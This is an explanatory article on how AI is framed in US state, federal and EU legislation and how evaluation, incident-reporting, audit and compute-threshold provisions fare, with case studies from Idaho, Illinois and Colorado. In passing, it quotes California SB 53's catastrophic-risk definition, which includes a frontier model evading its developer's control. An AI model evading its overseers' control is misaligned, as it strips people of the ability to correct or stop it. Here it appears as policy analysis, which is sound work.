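# How legislators frame AI and which safety provisions survive

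## Frames, safety provisions and how to tell whether one affects the other

Since 2019, legislators in the United States and the European Union have proposed laws that would require companies and public bodies to test their artificial intelligence (AI) systems, report serious failures or submit to outside checks. US state legislatures alone took up nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022 (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). Some people arguing over these bills talk about lost jobs, some about unfair treatment of minorities, some about a race with China, and some about weapons or systems that escape human control. Political scientists call each of these ways of describing AI a frame.

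Some proposed duties become law intact, while others are weakened, delayed by years or dropped. The dominant frame in a debate may affect the outcome, but so may lobbying, party control or a public scandal, and separating their effects takes care.

### What a frame is

Most research on framing starts from the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993). To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable or memorable, in order to promote a particular view. That view can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which treated foreign civil wars as a problem, communist rebels as the cause and US support for the other side as the remedy. *Framing with facts* (2026), a study of Swiss debates over pesticides, still describes this definition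 as the most influential in research on how people communicate frames.

Frames are likely to matter for legislation because the remedy people favor depends on the problem they see. A test for unequal results between groups looks like the obvious remedy if the problem with AI is unfair hiring, but few people would choose that test first if the problem is a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

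Frames can change opinion in experiments. Entman recounts the best-known one, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one program would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome. Entman warns, however, that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody, since readers bring their own beliefs to it. A hearing transcript full of talk about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that such talk influenced anyone.

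Legislation is more complicated because many people frame the same bill at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call the way people collectively understand and discuss a policy its "policy image". A new image can draw in a new institution, or venue, which then tends to reinforce the image because each institution looks after its own concerns. *The Two Faces of Framing* (Baumgartner and Mahoney, 2007) gives the example of a rule on transporting live animals, which is at once about animal welfare, transport, public health, competitiveness and the powers of the EU. No single lobbyist decides which of these dominates the debate, and crises and scientific discoveries also shift it.

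The dominant frame is therefore the one to measure. It is the frame that participants use most, or give as their main reason, in a bill's findings, its hearings, its sponsors' statements and the governor's signing or veto message. One senator's memorable line is weak evidence of it. *Framing by the Flock* (Junk and Rasmussen, 2019) reached a compatible result for lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries, where frames helped advocates when a whole camp backed them.

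### Four frames for AI

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) draws on work by Dennis Chong, James Druckman and others to describe an issue frame as a package that reduces a many-sided issue to a simpler essence. Four such frames recur in AI legislation.

The jobs frame presents AI as something that displaces or controls workers. The subject of New York's Senate Bill S8831 suits this frame because the law covers public bodies' use of automated tools for employment decisions. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a study of how people read AI bills, used it as a test case. But a bill's subject does not determine its frame. The debate over Illinois's 2019 law on AI in video job interviews was mostly about transparency and privacy, according to Jacobson and colleagues.

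Under the bias frame, legislators describe AI as treating groups of people unfairly. For example, early supporters of Idaho's House Bill 118 of 2019 said that software for predicting which defendants should stay in jail before trial could allow racial bias, and the bill's original text required proof that such tools were free of it.

The competitiveness frame presents AI as a race, either for economic growth or against a rival country. Schiff treats these as two frames, "innovation" and "competition", but connects the United States Innovation and Competition Act, a bill the Senate passed in 2021, with both. The two are hard to separate in legislative debate, where the usual argument is that burdening American companies helps China.

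The catastrophe frame presents AI as a possible cause of mass harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model (roughly, one of the most powerful general-purpose models) doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a nuclear or biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

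### The provisions

A provision is one separable duty or power in a bill. Four types are common, and a provision's details matter as much as its type.

An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to test or assess an AI system for specified risks. SB 53 leaves most of this to the companies. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and summarize the results when it releases a new model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months. In the EU, a public authority can also do the testing. According to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) can evaluate a model itself, request that a company reduce a risk or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover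 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Incident reporting rules require a company to tell a public authority about specified failures within a set time. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Jurisdictions define incidents differently. In California, theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The European Commission interprets its own reporting duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters, even if nobody is hurt. The same theft could therefore require a report in the EU but not in California.

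In a third-party audit, a body outside the company checks whether the developer complies. People easily mistake weaker duties for an audit requirement. For example, SB 53 has a disclosure duty under which a large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but no outsider has to verify compliance.

A compute threshold determines which models, and so which companies, a law's other duties apply to, but imposes no duty itself. It is based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). SB 53 covers models above 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission's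 AI Office (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

A common approximation lets anyone check roughly where a model falls:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. The six comes from counting operations. For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

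6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is 3.6 times the European threshold and just over a third of the Californian one. With the same number of parameters, its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations. The formula only approximates the compute used in initial training on text. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model just below the threshold could cross it after its first training run.

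The approximation agrees with the Commission's own arithmetic. One example reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below 10^23, the EU's much lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. Another example has only 1 billion parameters but is above the threshold, because it used 370,000 hours of chip time, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Raising a threshold tenfold can therefore release a company from every duty in a bill without changing the wording of any of them.

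### Where a provision can be lost

In a US state, a bill usually goes first to a committee on its subject. Members hear witnesses, and a sponsor who is short of votes may give up a provision to get the rest through. An appropriations committee then reviews the bill's cost to the state, which puts a new office or a team of public inspectors at more risk than a paperwork duty on private companies. Members can amend the bill again on the floor, and the second chamber then repeats much the same process. Changes can come very late. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) records that the Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, just over three weeks before the governor signed it.

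A veto removes all of a bill's safety provisions at once. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) recounts that California's legislature passed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. The threat of a veto probably also affects bills before they reach the governor, since sponsors who expect one have a reason to cut provisions themselves.

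A bill's provisions can still change after it is signed. In New York, a governor can sign a bill after legislators agree to amend it in the next session, so the law that takes effect may differ from the text both chambers passed. A legislature can also delay a law's start date or repeal it, and Congress can override state law (preemption). SB 53 itself allows for some adjustments. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own.

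In the EU, by contrast, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a common text in private meetings called trilogues. There they can drop a provision in exchange for another concession without having to explain why in public.

### A test for framing

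The same test can apply to all of these settings. A coder, the person who sorts the text into categories, first reads the findings, testimony and messages and decides which frame dominates, and only then looks at what happened to the bill. The order matters because someone who already knows that an audit requirement failed will tend to see competitiveness arguments throughout the transcript.

Researchers look for frames in two broad ways. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) took six Senate hearings on AI oversight, listed who testified, and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Schiff used lists of keywords for a far larger collection of social media posts and news articles, and counted a text as carrying a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's words. Keywords make large collections manageable, but Entman objected to this sort of tallying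 when it treats every mention as equally important. SB 53 illustrates the difficulty. Its findings open with California's leadership in AI innovation, go on to medicine, wildfire prevention and public trust, and only later reach hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A word count might well give similar totals for benefits and risks. But the findings also name potential catastrophic risk as what the act "aims to address", and that stated purpose should outweigh the word count.

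The coder then follows each provision from introduction to the law in force. For example, a bill might start with a duty to report incidents within 15 days. If the law keeps the same deadline and coverage, the coder marks the duty as kept. The duty is weakened if the law extends the deadline to 60 days, narrows the definition of an incident or raises the compute threshold. It is postponed if it starts later than planned, and deleted if it is gone. A provision that is both weakened and postponed gets both codes. If legislators replace an audit with a disclosure duty, the audit counts as deleted, even if the new text sounds similar.

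The remaining evidence is timing. If sponsors stop talking about bias in March and legislators remove the bias test from the bill in April, framing is still a possible cause. If legislators removed the test before the language changed, the new language was more likely an excuse for a removal that had some other cause. There is also less reason to think framing had an effect when the dominant frame changes but the bill's text does not, or when legislators drop provisions while the frame stays the same.

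Passing the timing test is not enough to show that a frame produced a provision, because sponsors often pick a frame to fit provisions they already want. Baumgartner and Mahoney report on interviews with 82 lobbyists in the EU, 28 of whom said they changed their arguments to suit the audience. One represented a trade association working on chemicals regulation. The association talked to the Greens about testing the most dangerous substances first and to the left about the two million jobs in the industry, but its aim was the same. Early drafts can show whether a provision was in the text before anyone used the frame. If it was, the frame did not produce it, although it may have helped it survive.

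Looking only at enacted laws creates a different problem. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 legislative documents on labeling AI-generated content, and only 7 became law, so a researcher who started from enacted laws would have missed the other 36. Suppose ten bills with a bias frame all require audits, and eight die in committee while two pass intact. The audit requirement's survival rate would be 100% among the enacted laws but 20% among all ten bills. Jacobson and colleagues, who chose their cases from enacted laws, acknowledge that they could not directly observe bills that partisan conflict may have stopped.

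The hardest problem is that several possible causes tend to occur together. A new governor, a lobbying campaign and a change of vocabulary can all arrive in the same month. Schiff similarly notes that outside events or other actors could be driving both public and congressional attention to AI, which are statistically linked. Idaho's bill illustrates the difficulty. Its sponsor's emphasis shifted from bias to transparency, and an amendment then removed the bias requirement, which is the order that a framing explanation predicts. But the head of a bail industry association helped to draft and amend the bill, and also told the committee that transparency was its most important part. The timing alone cannot show whether the amendment resulted from the transparency argument or from the influence of the lobby making it.

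## What experiments, surveys and hearing studies have found

Experiments can separate the effect of a frame from the effects of lobbying or party control because they assign frames at random. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, ran such an experiment on US state legislators in late 2021. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 legislative offices, nearly all in the country, with information on AI policy and an invitation to a webinar that December.

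Each office got one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also differed in frame, stressing either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical consequences. One story was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

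Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34 percent, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. These increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a story would have raised that to 67. Schiff and Schiff detected no difference in legislators' engagement between the ethical and economic emails in either party.

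This is evidence against the simple account that safety provisions fail because American legislators listen only when the subject is growth or China. It is much weaker evidence about lawmaking. Clicking takes a staff member a few seconds, while a legislator who votes for an audit requirement can lose the support of a donor or a large employer. A legislator could read about Williams with interest and still vote to exempt the police. None of the emails used a catastrophe frame. Legislators in states without AI laws engaged more than others, and that group has presumably shrunk, since the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024 (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, *Regulating AI*, 2026).

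The similar response in both parties may also be specific to AI, or to AI in 2021. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a comparable trial in which researchers emailed legislators about childhood adversity, and some of the emails included figures on its economic costs in the legislator's own state. Including these figures increased engagement only among Democrats.

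Adam Zelizer ran an experiment closer to actual lawmaking, though it did not involve AI. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview, he describes preparing briefings on 16 real bills in a Southern state legislature. He briefed about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills each and looked at how this changed their positions. A researcher could run a similar experiment with an AI bill, presenting the same audit requirement to some legislators as protection against bias and to others as protection against catastrophe. That would test whether a frame wins votes for a provision, although a later amendment could still remove the provision.

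### Where legislators' frames come from

Clicks show what legislators will read, but not where they get their own language. For the social media and news study introduced earlier, Schiff collected about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

In those three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, and the share that mentioned geopolitical competition, mainly with China, rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. The share of the public's AI tweets that mentioned ethics grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. But a frame can be mentioned often without being dominant. In an earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) judged that attention to ethics in US AI policy was still partly superficial, and that concern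 about innovation and geopolitical competition had partly absorbed it.

To see whether the public influenced Congress, Schiff used a regression of this form:

Congress's AI tweets in a week = a + b × (public AI tweets in the same week) + error

The number *b* measures how closely Congress's weekly tweets and the public's tweets on the same subject move together. The error term follows an ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average), which allows for trends and for the tendency of one week's count to resemble the last. Without it, the two series could look connected just because both were growing. The table gives the change in Congress's weekly tweets when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical departure from its average. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none.

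| Subject of the tweets | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public led Congress only in discussing AI in general or in economic terms. For ethics, it is safer to conclude that the data can't show whether the public led. The estimate is well above zero, but Congress sent only about two tweets a week about AI ethics.

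A model of tweets from the same week cannot show whether the public led Congress or followed it. When Schiff reversed the roles and treated Congress as the possible influence, public tweeting rose by only 2.4 percent. That small rise is weak evidence of a one-way effect, because the p-value was almost the same (0.002) and congressional tweets, which average fewer than seven a week, will probably swing more in percentage terms than public tweets, which average 31,000. A vector autoregression, which uses each group's activity in the previous two weeks to predict what the others do next, provides better evidence. It gave the same pattern, with public attention accounting for 9 or 10 percent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI.

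Hearing witnesses may have turned Congress toward ethics and China, even if ordinary Twitter users did not. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from 2023 and 2024 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Leach reports 21 witnesses in one place but elsewhere counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, so industry supplied roughly half to three-fifths of the witnesses. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

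Leach argues that industry witnesses set out these ideas and senators took them up. The order of events supports this in one case. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

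Other examples fit less well. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first. Senator Chris Coons also raised the values of the Chinese Communist Party at the first hearing, well before an executive at the fifth warned against copying China's approach to regulation. Senators may therefore have brought the China frame to the hearings themselves. Schiff's data also suggest this, since Congress was already tweeting more about competition by 2019, with no sign that the public was leading it.

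In her testimony, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of rules for the technology itself. Taken literally, this would exclude a compute threshold, which applies to a model regardless of how it is used. The catastrophe frame also appeared. Altman feared that the industry could do significant harm to the world. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he did not expect a pause in development. Leach looked for narratives that served the industry and did not count how often each frame appeared, so the study cannot show which one dominated.

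Migineishvili and colleagues scored reports from 18 state committees set up to study AI, rating how deeply each discussed benefits and risks in different sectors. They found that the reports emphasized benefits more and often discussed risks only cursorily. So optimism about AI was common in state government as well as in hearings full of technology executives.

### Agreement about the problem, disagreement about the remedy

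In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues followed up the email experiment with a survey sent to 7,355 state legislators. Replies came from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, and people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

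Subject to those cautions, the results show that the parties largely agreed there was a problem. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent of respondents said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 27 percent said that the risks would not be too difficult to address. The first statement was chosen by 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. About two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. Neither result differed significantly between the parties.

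Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Most Republicans preferred looser government oversight, and 38 percent chose formal regulation, compared with 67 percent of Democrats. The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so even if it had been random, this 29-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Support for increasing the government's own AI expertise was also about 31 points lower among Republicans, which matters for any provision that needs public inspectors.

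When asked about an actual evaluation mandate, 45 percent of respondents supported a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between parties. Since 73 percent called the risks a major concern, at least 28 percent were worried but did not back this remedy. Even after legislators are persuaded that AI is risky, most of the work of passing an evaluation mandate may therefore remain. The answers also suggest that parties will fight less over requiring companies to assess their own models than over having a public agency check the results.

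Problem and remedy are also separate in much newer and larger data on the jobs frame. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a language model to sort 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. It recorded separately whether speakers presented AI's effect on work as a threat or an opportunity and what they wanted done about it. Adoption and investment made up 55.2 percent of the proposed responses, regulation or restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation for workers 2.3 percent. Even in 2026, fewer than 1 percent of all speeches were about AI and work.

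Parties that described AI as a threat did not always favor regulating it. The radical left mostly described AI as a threat and mostly wanted to restrict it. Social democrats described it as a threat about as often as an opportunity, but still leaned toward adoption.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favor adoption, after controlling for party family, country and year. This makes it harder to attribute a party's position on regulation to its framing alone. If a party starts talking about opportunity and drops its demand for regulation after taking office, holding office may have caused both changes.

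### Votes and enacted bills

Votes are more closely tied to which provisions survive than clicks, tweets or speeches are. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) examined 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final-passage roll calls. Two coders classed bills as consumer protection if they aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI, prevent discrimination or promote equal opportunity. Colorado's 2022 rules for government use of facial recognition fell into this group, while a Utah partnership between universities and businesses did not.

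On consumer protection bills, the estimated probability of a yes vote was 99.8 percent for Democrats and 84 percent for Republicans. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills. Parinandi and colleagues point out that bills that reach a final vote usually pass. Much of the conflict had probably taken place earlier, in the committees where provisions change.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of framing either, because a bill that promises to protect consumers usually also puts duties on companies, and Republicans may have disliked those duties however the bill was framed. Separating the effect of framing from that of the duties would require comparing bills with the same duties but different stated purposes.

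The jobs frame may also have affected whether states legislated at all. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared voters would see AI as destroying jobs and avoided the subject in hard times. That is plausible, but they infer it from economic statistics, not from anything the legislators said.

Voting on AI became more partisan over the study period, and by 2022 the average AI vote showed more party unity than the average vote on all subjects. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated" because its data stop in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

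*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (Kim, 2025) extends the record to 2025 with more than 600 state bills. Democratic sponsors concentrated on oversight and reducing risk, and Republican sponsors on school curricula, safety and the regulation of content. Bills were more likely to pass when they had many co-sponsors or when the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Risk bills might therefore pass in Democratic states simply because Democrats control those states, even if talk of risk persuades nobody.

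Heonuk Ha, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed alongside Parinandi, found that Democrats in Congress were more active in AI legislation than Republicans and more positive about promoting the technology. The two parties are therefore not simply promoters and critics of AI.

The catastrophe frame is hard to find in any of these figures. Schiff's ethics category included safety along with bias and human rights, Parinandi and colleagues divided bills only by whether they protected consumers, and Chueri and Törnberg studied only speeches about work. When asked in August 2025 about fears of human extinction and mass unemployment, Parinandi said policymakers were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem". That may have been true of most states, but California's legislature had passed SB 1047 the year before.

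### From bills to provisions

None of these studies follows a particular duty from a bill's introduction to the law in force, so none can show that a frame caused the duty to be kept or dropped. Counting whole bills can also miss the loss of a provision, as with Idaho's 2019 law. Parinandi and colleagues describe the law as a ban on algorithmic bias in bail and sentencing, and call Idaho the most notable exception to Republican states' reluctance to pass consumer protection laws. A list of enacted laws counts Idaho as a consumer protection success, although the bias requirement did not survive amendment.

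It is also hard to tell why bills failed. Most of the unsuccessful bills in *AI Watermarking* lapsed because the legislative session ended. Some may have had determined opponents and others may just have run out of time, but a lapse requires no vote or explanation, so the outcome alone doesn't show which bills were opposed.

Copying also makes it harder to draw conclusions from counting frames in the text of bills. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between 2023 and April 2025 and found that legislators often borrowed language from one another. In its report on the project, the ACLU (2026) warns that small changes to copied language can be significant. For example, a legislator could keep another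 state's findings about discrimination word for word but raise the threshold that decides which companies the bill covers. Both bills would then have the same frame, but the provision would be weaker in the copy.

Kim found that much of the similarity between bills came from sponsors reintroducing them in later sessions or filing duplicates in the same session. Versions of the same bill are not independent tests of a frame, but they are still useful for the timing test because they show when a provision changed.

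## Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, 2019 to 2022: what happened when bills were about bias

In Idaho in February 2019, supporters of an AI bill changed their main argument, and eight days later the House amended the bill to match. Illinois and Colorado each passed two laws regulating AI between 2019 and 2022, and only one of each state's two laws was mainly about bias. Jacobson and colleagues reconstructed the debates in all three states from hearings, floor speeches and votes.

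### Idaho's bias test

Idaho's House Bill 118 grew out of a dispute over bail. Greg Chaney, the Republican representative who sponsored the bill, writes in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019) that in 2018 a movement that included the state's Supreme Court wanted to end the constitutional right to bail and rely on software to help decide which defendants to detain before trial. Such tools can be as simple as the one in Ada County, which uses eight questions to score a defendant from 0 to 14 and place them in one of six risk categories, according to KTVB's *Predicting risk*.

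Chaney and a Democratic senator, Cherie Buckner-Webb, presented the bill as protection against racial bias. "Nobody wants to see racial bias baked into our system," Chaney said in KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*. But he also complained in the same interview that vendors would not reveal how they calculated scores.

The original text of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) dealt with both complaints. Public bodies could not use a tool until someone had shown it to be "free of bias", and they had to publish a report validating it. All records used to build or validate a tool also had to be open to the public, and nobody could use trade secrets to withhold them from a party to a criminal case.

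To be free of bias, a tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for legally protected groups as for everyone else, and its errors had to be balanced between them. These two conditions can conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who would miss court or commit a new crime, *a* the share of those people whom the tool flags as high risk, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then:

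share of flags that are correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that *p* is 40 percent in one group and 20 percent in another, and the tool's errors are balanced, with *a* at 70 percent and *f* at 20 percent in both. Among 1,000 defendants in the first group, the tool flags 280 people correctly and 120 wrongly, so 70 percent of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 in the second group, it flags 140 correctly and 160 wrongly, so only 47 percent are correct. If successful prediction means that a flag is equally reliable for both groups, no tool can both predict successfully and balance its errors while *p* differs, unless it never flags anyone by mistake.

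### Eight days in February

The House Judiciary committee heard the bill on 19 February. Kathy Griesmyer of the ACLU of Idaho testified in favor, saying that the tools "cannot avoid racial bias" because their predictions reflect existing disparities in the justice system. Her argument was awkward for the bill, because a rule against biased tools would ban every tool if all of them are biased.

Representative Hartgen disputed that the bias existed. Mark Manweiler opposed the bill on behalf of the state's criminal defense lawyers, calling it a "solution in search of a problem" and saying it was holding up bail reform. He thought the real unfairness was the existing bail system's bias against people without money. The bill's supporters included a civil liberties group and the bail industry, which loses business when judges release people without bail.

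Chaney responded with an argument about transparency, telling Hartgen there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor", according to Jacobson and colleagues. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, who had helped draft the bill, urged members to open the tools to researchers even if they did nothing about bias. The committee narrowly approved the bill, and Chaney offered to amend it.

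The House took up his amendment on 27 February. The Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019) deleted both the bias test and the validation report. It also strengthened the public-access duty by extending the limit on trade secret claims to civil cases and letting defendants see the calculations behind their own scores. The Senate then made smaller changes. In the final text, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), the limit on these claims covers only records the law requires to be public.

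Little opposition remained when the amended bill reached the House floor. According to the Idaho Legislature's record, the House passed it 66–2, with Hartgen in favor, and the Senate passed its own version 33–0. The House then approved the Senate version 60–0, and the governor signed it on 28 March.

### Why Idaho dropped the test

The order of events fits a framing explanation, but the public-access duty was in the bill from the start, so the new emphasis on transparency at most helped it survive. People were also making the transparency argument before the hearing. On 18 February, Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, rated the bill favorably for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, because it would increase public access to information.

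Chaney also gave a practical reason for deleting the test. He wrote that the biggest pushback came when it emerged that the tools could not be shown to be free of bias. According to him, their users "basically admitted" that the tools were probably biased, so the bill would have eliminated them. If that is right, some opponents agreed with Chaney about the problem but rejected his remedy because they would have lost their tools. He estimated that 33 of Idaho's 44 counties used one. Griesmyer thought people had taken the bill as an attack on Ada County's tool in particular.

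A sponsor has an obvious reason to say that the critics conceded the point, and Chaney was inconsistent about what he wanted. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he said he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones. Within days, he wrote that eliminating them would not have been a good outcome. Still, Jacobson and colleagues also found disputes over whether the test was technically and logistically feasible, and the arithmetic above gives that objection some support.

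The bail industry's influence is a weaker explanation for the deletion. A ban on the tools would have protected bail companies, so they had good reason to keep the bias test. In JURIST's *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (2019), published 15 days after the House deleted the test, Clayton still praised the bill for requiring proof that tools were free of bias, although he considered open data even more important. Industry lobbying probably explains the bill's existence better than the loss of its main provision.

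The public-access duty also met little determined opposition. Chaney had expected the tools' developers to defend their trade secrets, but John Arnold, whose organization Arnold Ventures had developed a tool used in Kentucky, endorsed openness and suggested that charities could build tools if private companies withdrew.

Transparency provisions do not always pass so easily. In 2026, a bipartisan Colorado bill would have reopened the records used to assess parolees' risk. Roberts reports in *Colorado House bill aims to make sure parolee risk assessment records* that the Senate narrowed the bill to cover only the total score and the resulting level of supervision. Matt Soper, one of its House sponsors, said senators had "watered down the bill".

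### Illinois: notice in 2019, race data in 2021

Illinois's 2019 bill covered software that analyzes job applicants' video interviews. It required employers to tell applicants about the software, explain how it worked and get their consent. The bill drew little outside interest, and two of the three people who registered support at a House hearing represented the Chamber of Commerce. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, called it a good "personal protection bill". The criticism Jacobson and colleagues record came from a Democrat, Representative Flowers, who argued that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software.

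Even so, legislators weakened it. LegiScan's *Bill Amendment* (2019) shows that the Senate dropped the requirements that notice and consent be in writing. The Senate also limited what employers had to explain to the "general types of" characteristics that the software evaluated. In return, applicants gained the right to have their videos deleted within 30 days of asking. The debate had centered on transparency and privacy, so a bias frame cannot explain why the notice and consent duties became weaker.

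Jaime Andrade, the law's House sponsor, introduced an amendment in 2021 that was explicitly about race. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047*, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of videos to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they select, reject and hire. A state department must then report each year on whether the data show racial bias. LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019) and *IL HB0053* (2021) list the votes on the two bills.

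| Stage | 2019: notice and consent | 2021: race data |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | 25–0 (Labor and Commerce) | 12–0 (Cybersecurity, Data Analytics and IT) |
| House floor | 101–3 | 112–5 |
| Senate committee | 15–0 (Labor) | 6–3 (Judiciary) |
| Senate floor | 58–0 | 43–11 |

Opposition barely changed in the House but rose from zero to a fifth of the votes cast in the Senate. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the opposition to a small bloc of Republicans. Other Republicans supported the bill, including Representative Wheeler, who called the reporting duty "dipping our toe in the water". Opponents objected to the duty itself, calling it a burden on small businesses. Because the 2021 bill changed both the frame and the duty, the votes cannot show which change reduced support.

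The vote became more divided, but LegiScan lists no amendments to the 2021 bill, so the race-reporting duty became law as introduced, unlike the popular notice and consent duties of 2019. If a bias frame by itself made provisions vulnerable, one would expect the opposite.

However, the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (2023) told legislators in June 2023 that it had received no data from employers, and it received none for the year ending in November 2024 either. The word "solely" is probably part of the reason, since an employer can avoid reporting by having a recruiter help choose whom to interview. Some employers may also have ignored the law, which has no enforcement provisions. "Solely" was in the bill from the beginning, so comparing the introduced and final versions would not reveal the limit. Sponsors may sometimes weaken a provision before introducing the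 bill.

### Colorado: insurers in 2021, facial recognition in 2022

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 required insurers to test their own AI systems for discrimination and report the results. Legislators argued over how much racial bias existed in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should correct it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations testified in favor. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for sweeping changes and exclusions, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

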